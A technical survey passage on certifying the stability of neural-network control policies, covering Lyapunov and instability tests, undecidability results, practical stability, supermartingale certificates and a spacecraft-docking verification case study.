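Kellett also reviews theorems that prove instability with a function similar to a Lyapunov function. In Chetaev's version, V is positive at some states arbitrarily close to the goal and rises at every nearby state where it is positive, so a trajectory from one of those states must leave the neighbourhood. Kellett states the theorem in continuous time, but the same argument works in discrete time if V and g are continuous. For the closed loop (1.1x₁, 0.5x₂), the function V = x₁² − x₂² increases by 0.21x₁² + 0.75x₂² per step, which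 proves instability. The verifiers that check the decrease condition can also check this one, with the sign reversed.

If the eigenvalue test succeeds, one can certify a small region around the goal, then simulate the policy from every counterexample the search returned. A trajectory that enters this region will converge, barring rounding errors, so the counterexample shows a fault only in V. If the trajectory settles elsewhere, the requested region is too large.

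A simulation that ends before either happens is inconclusive. The loop x/√(x² + 1) is still 0.01 from the goal after 10,000 steps, which could easily be mistaken for a steady-state offset. Convergence in every simulation doesn't establish stability either, because the trajectories may first move far from the goal. One should therefore also record each trajectory's greatest distance from the goal and check that it shrinks as the starting distance shrinks.

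Every state x on a k-step cycle satisfies gᵏ(x) = x. The chattering and the limit cycle described earlier both have k = 2. For a ReLU policy with linear dynamics, a mixed-integer solver can search for short cycles by connecting k copies of the closed loop, requiring the last state to equal the first, and excluding a small ball around the goal.

An exact solution distinguishes a cycle from very slow convergence, which a simulation may not. If no solution exists, that rules out only cycles of k steps. The number of possible sequences of pieces grows exponentially with k, so the test is practical only for short cycles. For smooth dynamics, computer-assisted proofs like those for the pendulum policies described earlier can serve the same purpose.

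### Proving that a family contains no certificate

When V is a weighted sum of fixed functions, each sampled state gives a linear inequality on the weights. If a finite set of these inequalities has no solution, then no choice of weights gives a certificate on any region that includes those states, and sampling more states can't help because it only adds constraints.

Two states can be enough. Suppose one step takes (x₁, x₂) to (u, −1.1x₁), and the policy is u = 1.1·ReLU(x₂) + 0.5·ReLU(−x₂). From (0, 1), the trajectory is (1.1, 0), (0, −1.21), (0.605, 0), (0, −0.666) and so on. After the first few steps from any start, the state shrinks to 55% of its size every two steps, so the loop is asymptotically stable. Now try a quadratic V = px₁² + 2qx₁x₂ + rx₂²:

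- The step from (1, 0) to (0, −1.1) requires 1.21r < p.
- The step from (0, 1) to (1.1, 0) requires 1.21p < r.

Adding these gives 1.21(p + r) < p + r, which is impossible because p and r must be positive, so no quadratic can certify this loop. Scaling both states down gives the same contradiction, so a smaller region doesn't help either.

In larger problems, a linear programming solver finds the contradiction. If the inequalities have no solution, some weighted sum of them is a contradiction, and the solver can return the weights. Checking this sum in exact arithmetic confirms that the contradiction isn't a rounding error. If the inequalities require a minimum rate of decrease, the contradiction rules out only certificates that decrease at least that fast.

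This test doesn't work for a neural network V because the network's output is not linear in its weights. One can freeze every layer except the last and test the last layer's weights, but a contradiction then rules out only networks with those same frozen weights.

### When no polynomial is enough

If quadratics fail, the natural next step is to raise the degree of V, but for some stable systems no degree is high enough. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo published a simple example in 2011, in continuous time:

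ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y

ẋ and ẏ are the rates of change of the state variables x and y. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) gives the exact solution, in which a trajectory from (k, k) reaches (eᵏ⁻¹, 1) after time ln k. With k = 10, the trajectory goes from (10, 10) to (8103, 1) before turning back towards the goal.

*Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) proves that no polynomial V is a Lyapunov function for this system by comparing its values at two points on a trajectory. The trajectory starts at (k, k) and later reaches (eᵏ⁻¹, 1). As k grows, V grows at most like a power of k at the first point, but exponentially at the second if V(x, 1) depends on x. (If it doesn't, the same argument works from (k, ck) with a different c.) So for large k, V is higher at the later point, whereas a Lyapunov function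 must decrease along the trajectory. The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² is a valid certificate because the logarithm reduces the exponential growth to linear growth. For k = 10, it falls from 104.6 to 19.0 between the two points. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* proves that no ratio of polynomials works for this system either.

The obstacle in this example comes from fast growth far from the goal, as *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) points out. Near the goal, the linear approximation is stable and a quadratic V works. But there are also stable systems for which polynomials fail on every region, however small. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) gives one of degree seven. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, found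 a simpler one of degree three. With r as the distance from the goal and θ as the angle, it is

ṙ = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ), θ̇ = r²

The state circles the goal. Its distance from the goal, r, can grow about 34-fold during part of each turn, but shrinks to 0.2% of its starting value over a full turn. A valid Lyapunov function V must offset the temporary growth by varying strongly with the angle θ. Liu and Fitzsimmons prove that no polynomial of any degree can vary this way, and they checked the main result in the proof assistant Lean. The function r²e^(−5 sin 2θ) works, and so does an explicit ratio of polynomials. A small change in the family of candidate functions can therefore make a certificate possible when raising the polynomial degree cannot.

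Exponential convergence usually removes this problem on a bounded region. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* cites a theorem by Peet that polynomial systems with locally exponential convergence have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded regions. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2021) extends this to discrete-time systems with polynomial dynamics and a neural network policy. Korda's theorem assumes that a twice-differentiable function W exists that is at least ‖x‖² and falls by at least ‖x‖² at each step. That assumption can fail for a ReLU policy. The one-ReLU loop converges exponentially but has no polynomial certificate, so it has no such W.

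### Testing the learner and the verifier

If V is linear in its weights, the learner rarely causes the failure, because its search is convex. If V is a neural network, the simplest way to check whether the learner caused the failure is to restart it from different random weights. Failure in every run is still weak evidence that the family of candidate functions is too small, because all the runs may share the same poor settings.

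A more informative test is to simulate the closed loop from many states, add up a suitable function of the distance from the equilibrium along each trajectory, and train the network V to match these totals. If V then meets the decrease condition at the samples, the earlier training had missed a promising candidate. If V cannot fit the totals, a larger network may help. Running the same software on a linear policy with a known certificate is also useful, since failure there would suggest a problem with the software or its settings.

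One can test the verifier by computing V(g(x)) − V(x) in higher precision at the state it returned. If the result is zero or positive, the candidate Lyapunov function is wrong. If it is negative and meets any required rate of decrease, the counterexample is false, and the verifier needs a smaller tolerance.

If the verifier ran out of time instead, the location of the unresolved boxes can suggest why. Boxes clustered around the goal suggest that the margin there is too small for the verifier's tolerance. For the loop x/√(x² + 1) with V = x², the decrease is x⁴/(x² + 1), so a verifier with an error of one millionth cannot confirm it within about 0.03 of the goal. Unresolved boxes elsewhere usually indicate loose bounds, but they should be searched for violations first. A second verifier can also settle the matter, as in Yarbrough and colleagues' proof for the robot arm, where two other verifiers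 had run out of time on the same valid V.

### Why no procedure can settle every case

Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis proved in 2001 that stability is undecidable for saturated linear systems. In these systems, the current state x is multiplied by a matrix A, and each component of the result is clipped to between −1 and 1 to give the next state. Their result means that no algorithm can correctly determine in finite time, for every matrix A of rational numbers, whether all trajectories converge stably to zero. They proved the same for continuous piecewise affine systems with only three state variables. Proofs of such results typically show that these systems can simulate a computer, so a general test for stability could also be used to determine whether any program halts.

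Korda applied the theorem to ReLU policies. Because ReLU units can reproduce clipping, a ReLU policy can reproduce any saturated linear system if the next state equals the action. Stability is therefore undecidable for linear systems with ReLU policies. So no formula can calculate from a policy's weights how large a search must be before its failure shows that the policy is unstable. With such a formula, one could search up to that size and declare the policy unstable if the search failed, which would be the algorithm that Blondel and colleagues ruled out.

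A failed search doesn't show instability even when the search is guaranteed to succeed eventually on every stable system. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, study continuous-time systems whose rates of change are polynomials with all terms of the same degree. Every stable system of this kind has a Lyapunov function of a particular rational form, and an algorithm can decide whether one of a given degree exists. Trying one degree after another therefore finds a certificate for every stable system, but runs forever on an unstable one. Shevchenko and colleagues prove that stability is undecidable for polynomials of every odd degree from three upwards once there are enough state variables, so no algorithm can compute in advance how long to wait. They formalised the theorem in Lean. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov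 stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, used AI models to prove a related result for the weaker property that trajectories stay near the goal.

Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, shows that stability remains undecidable for model predictive control even when all states lie in a box that trajectories never leave. In saturated systems, clipping puts every state in the box after one step, so restricting the problem to the box makes it no easier. Löfberg also proves undecidability with three state variables and six inputs, but leaves open the case of a few state variables and one input.

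*Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2014) makes the problem easier by allowing a small error. An algorithm must answer either that the system is stable or that some perturbation of size δ makes it unstable. If both are true, either answer counts as correct. An algorithm can always give a correct answer if the states and the time are bounded, but without those bounds the problem is undecidable again. The time limit matters because a slow divergence may become visible only after it.

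The underlying theorem is more useful for certificates, because a Lyapunov condition covers one step and needs no time limit. For any statement about real numbers in which every variable has bounds, the theorem guarantees an algorithm that returns either that the statement is false or that it becomes true when every inequality is relaxed by δ. One such statement is that some weights within given limits make V at least 2δ, and make it fall by at least 2δ in one step, at every state in a bounded region that excludes a small ball around the goal.

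- If the answer is "false", no V in the family has that margin.
- Otherwise, some V in the family is positive and falls by at least δ at every one of those states, so it is a valid certificate outside the ball.

The calculation may take far too long in practice, but it always ends.

These theorems concern algorithms that must answer correctly for every policy, so they don't show that any particular trained policy is hard to certify. The hardest cases encode computations in their weights, and there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary training to produce such weights. Löfberg concludes that a general method must sometimes give no answer, rely on conditions that are sufficient but not necessary, or run forever on some inputs.

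### A sensible order for the tests

It makes sense to begin with cheap tests that could make the rest unnecessary.

1. Solve g(x) = x. If the goal is not a solution, stop searching for a Lyapunov function for it. If there are other solutions in the region, shrink the region.
2. Compute the eigenvalues at the goal, or those of short sequences of pieces if the goal lies on a boundary. A proof of instability ends the search. If g is smooth there and all eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, certify a small region before trying a larger one.
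3. Simulate from the counterexamples and from random states until the trajectories enter the small certified region. If some never do, look for a cycle with an exact solver, and exclude those starts from the region.
4. Recompute the violation at each counterexample in higher precision, and discard false ones.
5. Collect the remaining counterexamples and test whether a linear family can satisfy all of them. If it can't, choose a richer family.
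6. Restart the learner, then give the verifier more time or try another verifier.

If the search still fails after all six steps, the policy may or may not be stable on the larger region. Any certificate found for a smaller region in step 2 remains valid.

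## Can a weaker certificate cover a policy that only gets close to the goal?

A policy that settles near its goal, or keeps crossing it, has no Lyapunov function for the goal. We can often still prove that the system ends up near the goal and stays there. The proof needs a decrease condition outside a small neighbourhood of the goal and a limit on where the system can go from inside that neighbourhood. Some published checks omit the limit and therefore prove much less.

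### Ending up near the goal

Practical stability means convergence to a stated neighbourhood of the goal rather than to the goal itself. Its core is ultimate boundedness, which means that every trajectory starting in a set S enters a smaller set Ω after finitely many steps and then stays there. Ultimate boundedness is uniform if the same limit on the number of steps holds for every start in S. Definitions of practical stability usually also limit how far the system may stray on the way to Ω.

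Suppose V falls at every state in the region X that is at least r from the goal. Let B be the ball of states within r of the goal, and let m be the highest value V takes in B or at any state the system can reach from B in one step. Let Ω be the states in X where V is at most m. As in the first section, choose a level c low enough that the system cannot jump out of X from a state where V is below c. If c is greater than m, let S be the states in X where V is below c.

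- From a state in B, V is at most m at the next step, by the choice of m.
- From a state in Ω outside B, V falls, so it stays below m.
- From a state in S outside Ω, V falls by at least some amount d > 0, because V and the closed loop are continuous. It therefore reaches m or less within about (c − m)/d steps.

So every trajectory from S enters Ω and stays there. The proof doesn't require the goal to be an equilibrium or V to be zero at the goal.

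The table applies this to the offset, the limit cycle and the chattering from earlier sections, and to one new closed loop, using V = x² in each case.

| Closed loop | Excluded radius r | Farthest next state from B | Proved final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72x + 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.194 | within 0.2 |
| x − 0.1 tanh(25x) | 0.04 | 0.036 | within 0.04 |
| x − 0.1 sign(x) | 0.06 | 0.1 | within 0.1 |
| 0.5x + max(0, 1 − 20\|x\|) | 0.05 | 1 | within 1 |

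The chattering loop is not continuous, but V falls by at least 0.002 per step outside the ball, so the argument still holds. The loop's final set is wider than the excluded ball because a state at 0.001 moves to −0.099.

In the last row, the state halves at every step until it comes within 0.05 of the goal, where the policy pushes it back out. From 1, it falls to 0.031 in five steps and then jumps to 0.39. The state never settles, but a verifier that skips the ball would find no violation, because V falls by 75% at every state outside it.

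The final set also depends on the shape of V, and it is tighter when V's level sets are closer to circular. If V = x₁² + 100x₂² and r = 0.05, then V reaches 0.25 inside the ball, so Ω extends at least 0.5 from the goal along the x₁ axis. This is ten times the excluded radius, even if the policy never moves a state out of the ball.

Bounding V at the next states from B takes one more run of the verifier. This is usually easier than checking the decrease condition near the goal, because the user can set m slightly higher than necessary to give the verifier a margin.

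*Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022) proves ultimate boundedness for piecewise affine networks that imitate a stabilizing policy. If the largest difference between the network and that policy is small enough, the system enters a scaled-down copy of S and stays there. The permitted difference determines how small that copy can be.

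### What a skipped neighbourhood leaves open

One reason to exclude a ball around the goal is the numerical difficulty there, described earlier. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) removes a ball from its dReal check for this reason. If the policy does converge to the goal, a local test can complete the proof inside the ball.

The other reason to exclude a ball around the goal, and the one Long and colleagues give, is that trained policies often settle near the goal rather than at it. In that case, the proof can't be completed without a limit on the next states.

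*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) points out that earlier work on learned certificates also depends on assumptions near the goal. Richards and colleagues assume that some neighbourhood of the goal is stable, while Chang and colleagues check the certificate's conditions only outside such a neighbourhood.

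If nothing limits the next states, a decrease outside the ball proves only that trajectories from a suitable starting set enter the ball. They may leave it again and possibly reach states that nobody has checked.

### Reaching a set without staying in it

For some tasks, entering the goal set is enough. A reach-while-avoid certificate proves that the system arrives there without passing through an unsafe state first. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use three conditions, with constants α > β and ε > 0:

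- V(x) ≤ β at every initial state
- V(x) − V(g(x)) ≥ ε at every state outside the goal set where V(x) ≤ β
- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state

The system starts with V at most β, and V falls by at least ε per step until the system reaches the goal set. The system can't reach an unsafe state on the way, because V would have to rise to α. If V has a lower bound, the decrease can't continue forever, so the system must enter the goal set within about (β − lowest value of V)/ε steps.

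These conditions are easier to meet than Lyapunov's because they don't apply inside the goal set. Mandal and colleagues exploit this by fixing V at a low value on all goal states and a high value on all unsafe ones. The third condition then holds automatically, and the verifier accepts any step that ends in the goal set.

The chattering policy has such a certificate. Suppose the initial states are those within 1 of the goal, the goal set is the states within 0.06, and the unsafe states are those at least 1.2 away. Then V = x² meets all three conditions with β = 1, α = 1.44 and ε = 0.002. The certificate guarantees that the policy reaches the goal set within 500 steps, although it never needs more than ten. But the policy doesn't stay there, because it cycles between 0.03 and −0.07, and −0.07 is outside the goal set.

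The certificate also doesn't prove safety after arrival. Mandal and colleagues define the task so that a trajectory must never contain an unsafe state, but the three conditions allow a step from a goal state straight into the unsafe set. This doesn't matter if the task ends on arrival, as in the spacecraft docking they studied, but it matters a great deal for a robot that has to remain upright.

Proving that a system will stay in a set is harder than proving that it reaches the set, because a finite trajectory can show that the system has arrived but not that it will stay. Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) say in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* that techniques for proving reachability are not sufficient for persistence (reaching a set and eventually staying in it).

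### Letting V rise for a few steps

A different relaxation keeps the claim of convergence to the goal but lets V rise temporarily. Long and colleagues choose a horizon of M steps. If x₁, …, x_M are the states that follow x, they require

(1/M)[σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x)

at every state x other than the goal. The weights σᵢ cannot be negative, their average must be at least 1, and they may depend on x. With M = 1 and σ₁ = 1, this is the ordinary decrease condition.

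If the weights can be chosen freely, the condition holds exactly when V drops below its current value at some point within the next M steps. If V were at least V(x) at all M later states, the left side would be at least V(x) too, and the condition would fail. Conversely, if V is lower at one of those states, putting all the weight on that state satisfies the condition.

In the earlier one-ReLU example, V = x² is always lower after two steps, so it satisfies the weaker condition with M = 2. A quadratic can therefore certify a closed loop that no polynomial could certify under the one-step condition.

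#### The stability proof

Convergence follows from moving repeatedly to a later state with lower V, starting from x. Stability also requires that trajectories starting near the goal stay near it. The printed proof of this has a gap because it assumes that a state with a smaller V is closer to the goal, which is not generally true. For example, with V = x₁² + 100x₂², the state (0.9, 0) has a smaller V than (0, 0.1), 0.81 compared with 1, but is nine times as far from the goal.

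Comparison bounds on V repair the proof. Suppose that

a‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ b‖x‖²

for some positive a and b. Whenever V is below its starting value, the state is at most √(b/a) times as far from the goal as it was at the start. In between, it can move further away for at most M − 1 steps. If each step increases the distance by a factor of at most L, where L ≥ 1, the total factor is at most √(b/a)·Lᴹ⁻¹.

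On a closed, bounded region, a continuous V that is positive away from the goal always has bounds of this kind, though not necessarily quadratic ones, so the theorem still holds there. Long and colleagues state explicit bounds only for their exponential convergence result. *MSACL* (2025), a method for training policies, combines a multi-step decrease with a penalty that keeps V between two quadratics.

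Even with the repair, the guarantee can be loose. For M = 20, the factor Lᴹ⁻¹ is about 6 when L = 1.1 and about 2,200 when L = 1.5.

Certified sublevel sets are no longer invariant. A trajectory can leave one for up to M − 1 steps, so the verifier must also prove that those states remain in the checked region.

#### Turning it back into a Lyapunov function

If the weights are the same at every state, a weighted version of the finite sum in the previous section gives an ordinary Lyapunov function. For M = 2 and weights that average 1, it is

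W(x) = V(x) + (σ₂/2)V(g(x))

In one step, W changes by the weighted average of the two later values of V minus V(x), and this difference is negative. Longer horizons work the same way, with more terms.

Long and colleagues give a different formula for W, which multiplies the later values of V by powers of a small number β. With this formula, W can rise even when the condition holds. Suppose one step sends positive x to −3x and negative x to −0.1x, and take V = |x| with weights 0.4 and 1.6. From x = 1, the next two states are −3 and 0.3. The weighted average of V is 0.84, below the starting value of 1, so the condition holds, as it does from negative states. Their rule permits any β below 0.2, but with β = 0.1, W rises from 1.3 to 3.03 in the first step. With the coefficient σ₂/2 = 0.8 instead, W falls from 3.4 to 3.24.

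### Certificates for fixed policies, checked by sampling

For trained policies, Long and colleagues start from the learned value function J and add a neural network φ as a correction:

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.01‖x‖²

This V is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, regardless of what the two networks output. The correction can only add to the first term, but some of the exact corrections for discounted problems had to subtract from J. A large φ can still outweigh a badly shaped J, and the longer horizon allows some of the remaining increases in V. In the earlier linear-quadratic example, horizons longer than two steps lower the smallest certified γ below 0.623, closer to the true limit.

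A second network chooses the weights σᵢ at each state. The training target is a weighted average at least 2% below V(x). Training adjusts both networks to reduce violations of this target on simulated trajectories and leaves the policy unchanged.

The tested policies came from SAC, PPO (proximal policy optimization, another actor-critic method) and TD-MPC, which learns a model of the dynamics and plans ahead with it. Both tasks begin with a swing-up, so the system often has to move away from the goal before approaching it. The pendulum's motor has only a fifth of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal.

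| Task | Policies | M | Excluded radius | Sampled states | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | 15 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Cart and pole | SAC, TD-MPC | 20 | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

Training the certificate took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and four hours for the cart and pole. Long and colleagues left out the PPO policy for the cart and pole because it failed from some starting states.

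These results are encouraging for unmodified policies and cover swing-up motions that earlier certified regions did not, but they are not proofs. With independent uniform samples, the pendulum result is compatible with violations on up to 0.03% of the state space. Long and colleagues say that formally verifying such policies, together with learned weights and certificates, remains computationally challenging. With M = 15, a verifier would have to follow the policy through 15 successive steps.

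The excluded balls limit the claim further. A ball of radius 0.5 includes states in which the pole leans about 29° from upright, so much of the balancing task lies inside it. The test doesn't limit where the system goes once it is inside the ball. Even a formal proof of the tested condition would show only that trajectories keep returning to the ball, provided they never leave the checked region.

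Adding a limit on the next states would give practical stability, but with a larger final set than before. This set would have to contain the states where V is at most m and every state the system can reach from them in M − 1 steps.

Long and colleagues did obtain formal proofs when they trained small policies jointly with their certificates, using fixed weights and the α,β-CROWN verifier. For a pendulum, going from one step to three increased the size of the certified region from 42.9 to 89.6. For a planar quadrotor, the gain was only 10%. Verification took longer with more steps.

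### When the disturbances are random

Constant random disturbances prevent a system from settling at a point even if the policy is perfect without them. One can then ask for V to fall on average. A ranking supermartingale, the certificate that Lechner and colleagues use, is a function V that is never negative and satisfies

average of V at the next state ≤ V(x) − ε

at every state outside a target set. Since V starts at V(x) and can't go below zero, the average number of steps before arrival is at most V(x)/ε. The probability of needing t steps or more is at most V(x)/(εt).

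Lechner and colleagues formally verified such certificates for fixed PPO policies with two layers of 128 ReLU units. The policies controlled a pendulum and a linear system with clipped actions, each with two state variables. The checked region contained states whose coordinates' absolute values summed to at most 0.5, and the target contained those with a sum of at most 0.2. These proofs cover policies trained by reinforcement learning, although the training had kept the policies' Lipschitz constants small.

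The proofs show that the system reaches the target, but they assume that it stays there, because the theorem applies only to targets that the closed loop cannot leave. The noise in these tests was bounded, so one could check this assumption by bounding all states the system can reach in one step from the target.

Ansaripour and colleagues try to remove the assumption. They require V to fall on average wherever it is at least some level b, including in part of the target. Outside the target, V must be at least b + h + δ, where h is the most that V can change in one step and δ is positive. When V rises above b, it is therefore at most b + h after that step. From there, the probability that the system leaves the target before V returns to b or below is at most (b + h)/(b + h + δ). They conclude that the system eventually stays in the target with probability 1.

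That conclusion doesn't follow, because the bound covers a single excursion and the system can make infinitely many. Suppose the state x lies between 0 and 5. Each step moves it down by 1 with probability 0.9 and up by 1 with probability 0.1, except that a step that would leave the range has no effect. Let V = x, b = h = δ = 1, and let the target be the states below 3. All the conditions hold, with an average decrease of at least 0.8. Five upward steps in a row have a probability of 1 in 100,000, so over unlimited time they happen repeatedly, and each time the state reaches 5, well outside the target. The conditions do prove that the system always returns to the target.

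Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, certify given policies in continuous time. If the certificate V is at most α at the start and at least β at unsafe states, the system reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − α/β. Checking a certificate for a pendulum with a neural network policy took about 15 seconds, and training needed about three such checks.

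They give a similar bound for staying in the target, but again with no condition where V is lowest. Noise of constant strength, as in their pendulum test, eventually pushes the system out of any bounded target, so the bound on staying cannot hold for unlimited time in that test. The bound for reaching the target safely doesn't have this problem.

Persistence also requires that V not rise on average inside the target. Since each step outside the target lowers V by at least ε on average, the expected total number of steps outside is then at most V(x)/ε, so with probability 1 the system eventually stays in the target. In the example with states from 0 to 5, V = x fails this condition at 0, where it rises by 0.1 on average.

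### Value functions that work as certificates

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose a reward so that the policy's value function supplies a certificate of this kind. Its theorems cover a broad class of tasks, including reaching a set, staying in it and visiting it repeatedly.

In the first design, the policy earns 1 at every step in a rewarded set U and 0 elsewhere. Let v(x) be its expected discounted reward. Outside U there is no immediate reward, so the Bellman equation gives

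v(x) = γ × (average of v at the next state)

The average of v at the next state is therefore v(x)/γ, which is higher than v(x) if the system can reach U from x. The certificate W(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − v(x) is never negative, and it falls on average outside U because v rises. W equals the policy's discounted cost when each step outside U has a cost of 1. Discounting often stops a value function from falling, but here the present cost of 1 exceeds the weighted average of present and later costs as long as the policy can reach U.

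For staying in a target, the theorem makes these assumptions:

- The starting states lie in a known set that the closed loop never leaves.
- The system reaches U with probability 1 from everywhere in that set.
- The expected time to reach U from outside the target has an upper bound.
- U is the largest part of the target that the system never leaves once it is there.

Knowing U already solves much of the problem, and Abate and colleagues call computing such sets generally unrealistic. Their second design does not require U. When the task is to stay in a target, it gives a fixed penalty for every step outside the target and applies discounting only at those steps. The theorem then requires a known bound on the expected total number of steps outside the target.

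In their example, each step halves the state and adds a random number between −0.1 and 0.1. The state starts at 100, and the target is the interval from −1 to 1. The state reaches the target in exactly seven steps and cannot leave. With γ = 0.99, the first design gives W = 6.79 at the start, 5.85 one step later, and zero in the target.

Both theorems assume that the policy already succeeds at the task, so neither can establish that an unknown policy does. But Abate and colleagues point out that one can check the conditions on W directly, and a successful check is a proof even if we don't know that the theorem's assumptions hold. To do this without retraining the policy, one chooses a new reward, estimates the policy's value function under that reward, and gives the estimate to a verifier.

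The certificate has so far been tested only where exact calculation is possible. On a 20-by-20 grid with walls, each move went in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. Each of eight tasks had one policy that always succeeds and one that sometimes fails. The certificate was valid for all eight successful policies and for none of the others. PRISM, an established program for checking probabilistic systems, independently gave success probabilities of 1 for the first group and between 0.02 and 0.83 for the second.

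In a continuous state space, a neural network would have to approximate the value function, and its errors could easily be larger than the small decreases required of W far from the target. Abate and colleagues leave that case open, including how to correct an estimate that fails the check.

### Comparing the claims

| Certificate | What it proves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | The system stays near the goal and converges to it | Coverage of policies that settle elsewhere |
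| Decrease outside a ball | The system enters the ball | Any claim about what happens next |
| Decrease outside a ball, with a limit on next states | The system enters a known set and stays there | Convergence to the goal |
| Reach-while-avoid | The system reaches the goal set safely | Staying there, and safety after arrival |
| Multi-step decrease at every state except the goal | The system converges to the goal | Sublevel sets that trajectories cannot leave, and fast verification |
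| Ranking supermartingale | The system reaches the target with probability 1, with a bound on the average time | Staying, unless the system cannot leave the target |
| Supermartingale that also doesn't rise inside the target | The system eventually stays in the target with probability 1 | A fixed time after which it stays |

For a fixed policy without random disturbances, the certificate in the third row is usually the best replacement for a Lyapunov function. The user should decide how large the final set can be, based on the task, before starting the search, because growing the excluded radius until the verifier succeeds may produce a set too large to be useful.

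## What happened when researchers tried to certify trained policies?

Several research groups have tried to verify a trained policy and ended up changing it. The fullest account is *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024), which concerns a simulated spacecraft. The researchers failed to verify an existing policy, retrained it with verification in mind, and then proved part of what they wanted. They also describe the methods that didn't work.

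### The spacecraft that moved away first

In the docking task, a small spacecraft must come within 0.5 m of another that stays at the origin, without exceeding a speed limit on the way. The state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. The moving spacecraft has a mass of 12 kg, and its thrusters can push with up to 1 newton in each direction.

The dynamics are linear and slow. Left at rest 10 m from the target, the spacecraft accelerates at about 0.00003 m/s², while a thruster can provide 0.083 m/s². So the policy has plenty of time to correct a mistake, unlike with a pendulum.

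The original policy came from a published aerospace benchmark. PPO had trained it, and it had two hidden layers of 256 tanh units. Mandal and colleagues wanted to prove that the spacecraft always docks, and the obvious quantity to track was its distance from the target. But the distance can rise for a while, for example when the spacecraft has to brake first. They therefore tried to prove a weaker property by induction over several steps. For some number of steps k, at least one of two sums must fall by a fixed amount ε:

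- |x| + |y|, a substitute for the distance
- |vₓ| + |v_y|, a substitute for the speed

These sums are piecewise linear, so the neural network verifier Marabou can handle them. The program divides the state space into subregions and tries each k from 1 to 20 in each subregion.

Verifying the original policy was slow, and in many regions Marabou found a counterexample for every k. One counterexample starts 0.74 m from the target, almost at rest. The policy moves the spacecraft steadily away and turns it around only after many steps. The spacecraft then heads for the target, so this is evidence of a long detour, not of instability. A Lyapunov function would have to fall throughout that detour, so distance to the target alone could not serve as one.

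Mandal and colleagues then retrained the policy, again with PPO.

| | Original training | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Starting distance | up to 150 m | up to 5 m |
| Docking radius | 0.5 m | 0.25 m |
| Inputs to the policy | position, velocity, speed, speed limit | position, velocity |
| Distance used in the reward | straight line | \|x\| + \|y\| |
| Hidden layers | 2 of 256 tanh units | 2 of 20 ReLU units |

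From the same starting state, the new policy flies almost directly to the target. Mandal and colleagues attribute much of this to the new reward function, which rewards each reduction in distance. It gives about 3 units per metre close to the target and 0.14 per metre at a distance of 5 m. But without discounting, these rewards add up to a total that depends only on the first and last distances, so a detour doesn't lower it. Discounting and the fuel penalty still favour a direct route. The smaller starting area or the smaller network may have helped just as much, but the experiment can't separate these effects because everything changed at once.

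### What the induction proved

For the new policy, Marabou proved the property in all 71 subregions of a region covering positions up to 25 m from the target in each coordinate and velocities up to 0.2 m/s. The starting positions used in training cover only about 3% of that area, so the property holds far beyond them. The number of steps needed ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. Subregions near the target were the hardest. The slowest subregion took 72 minutes, while the median was under two seconds.

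The property implies only that the spacecraft moves closer at some point, because its speed can't keep falling forever. This doesn't prove that it docks. Mandal and colleagues leave a second property to future work: whenever the spacecraft moves closer in one step, it must be closer by at least ε within some number of steps.

Even the two properties together would not be enough. Suppose a system alternates forever between two states:

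- distance 5 and speed 0.1
- distance 4 and speed 0.2

The distance falls after the first state and the speed falls after the second, so the first property holds with k = 1. The second property also holds, because each approach reduces the distance by one unit. Yet the system never comes closer than 4. A proof of docking needs a single quantity that keeps falling until the spacecraft arrives, and neither sum does that here.

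The check has two smaller gaps. It doesn't show that the spacecraft stays inside the region where the property holds. Also, neither sum can fall when the spacecraft is at rest exactly on the target, so the property can hold only if the check leaves out some states there.

### Three methods that failed on the same task

Mandal and colleagues first tried polar coordinates, in which the straight-line distance is one of the state variables. This made the property shorter, and they trained a policy with these inputs. But the equations of motion became highly nonlinear, and the piecewise-linear approximation they needed for the verifier was too complex to use.

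The researchers also tried reachability analysis, which follows whole sets of states instead of single trajectories. The forward version starts from the initial states and encloses every state the system can reach in k steps, then repeats until the enclosing set fits inside the docking region. The backward version starts from the docking region and looks for sets from which the system is certain to enter it. The forward sets never ended up inside the docking region, and the backward sets were difficult to make large enough.

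The third method divides the state space into cells and draws an arrow from one cell to another if some state in the first can reach some state in the second. If the graph has no cycles and no path out of the region, every trajectory must reach the target. Mandal and colleagues applied this to positions within 10 m and speeds up to 1.6 m/s. They found cycles, which grew longer as the cells got smaller, and every cell had a path out of the region.

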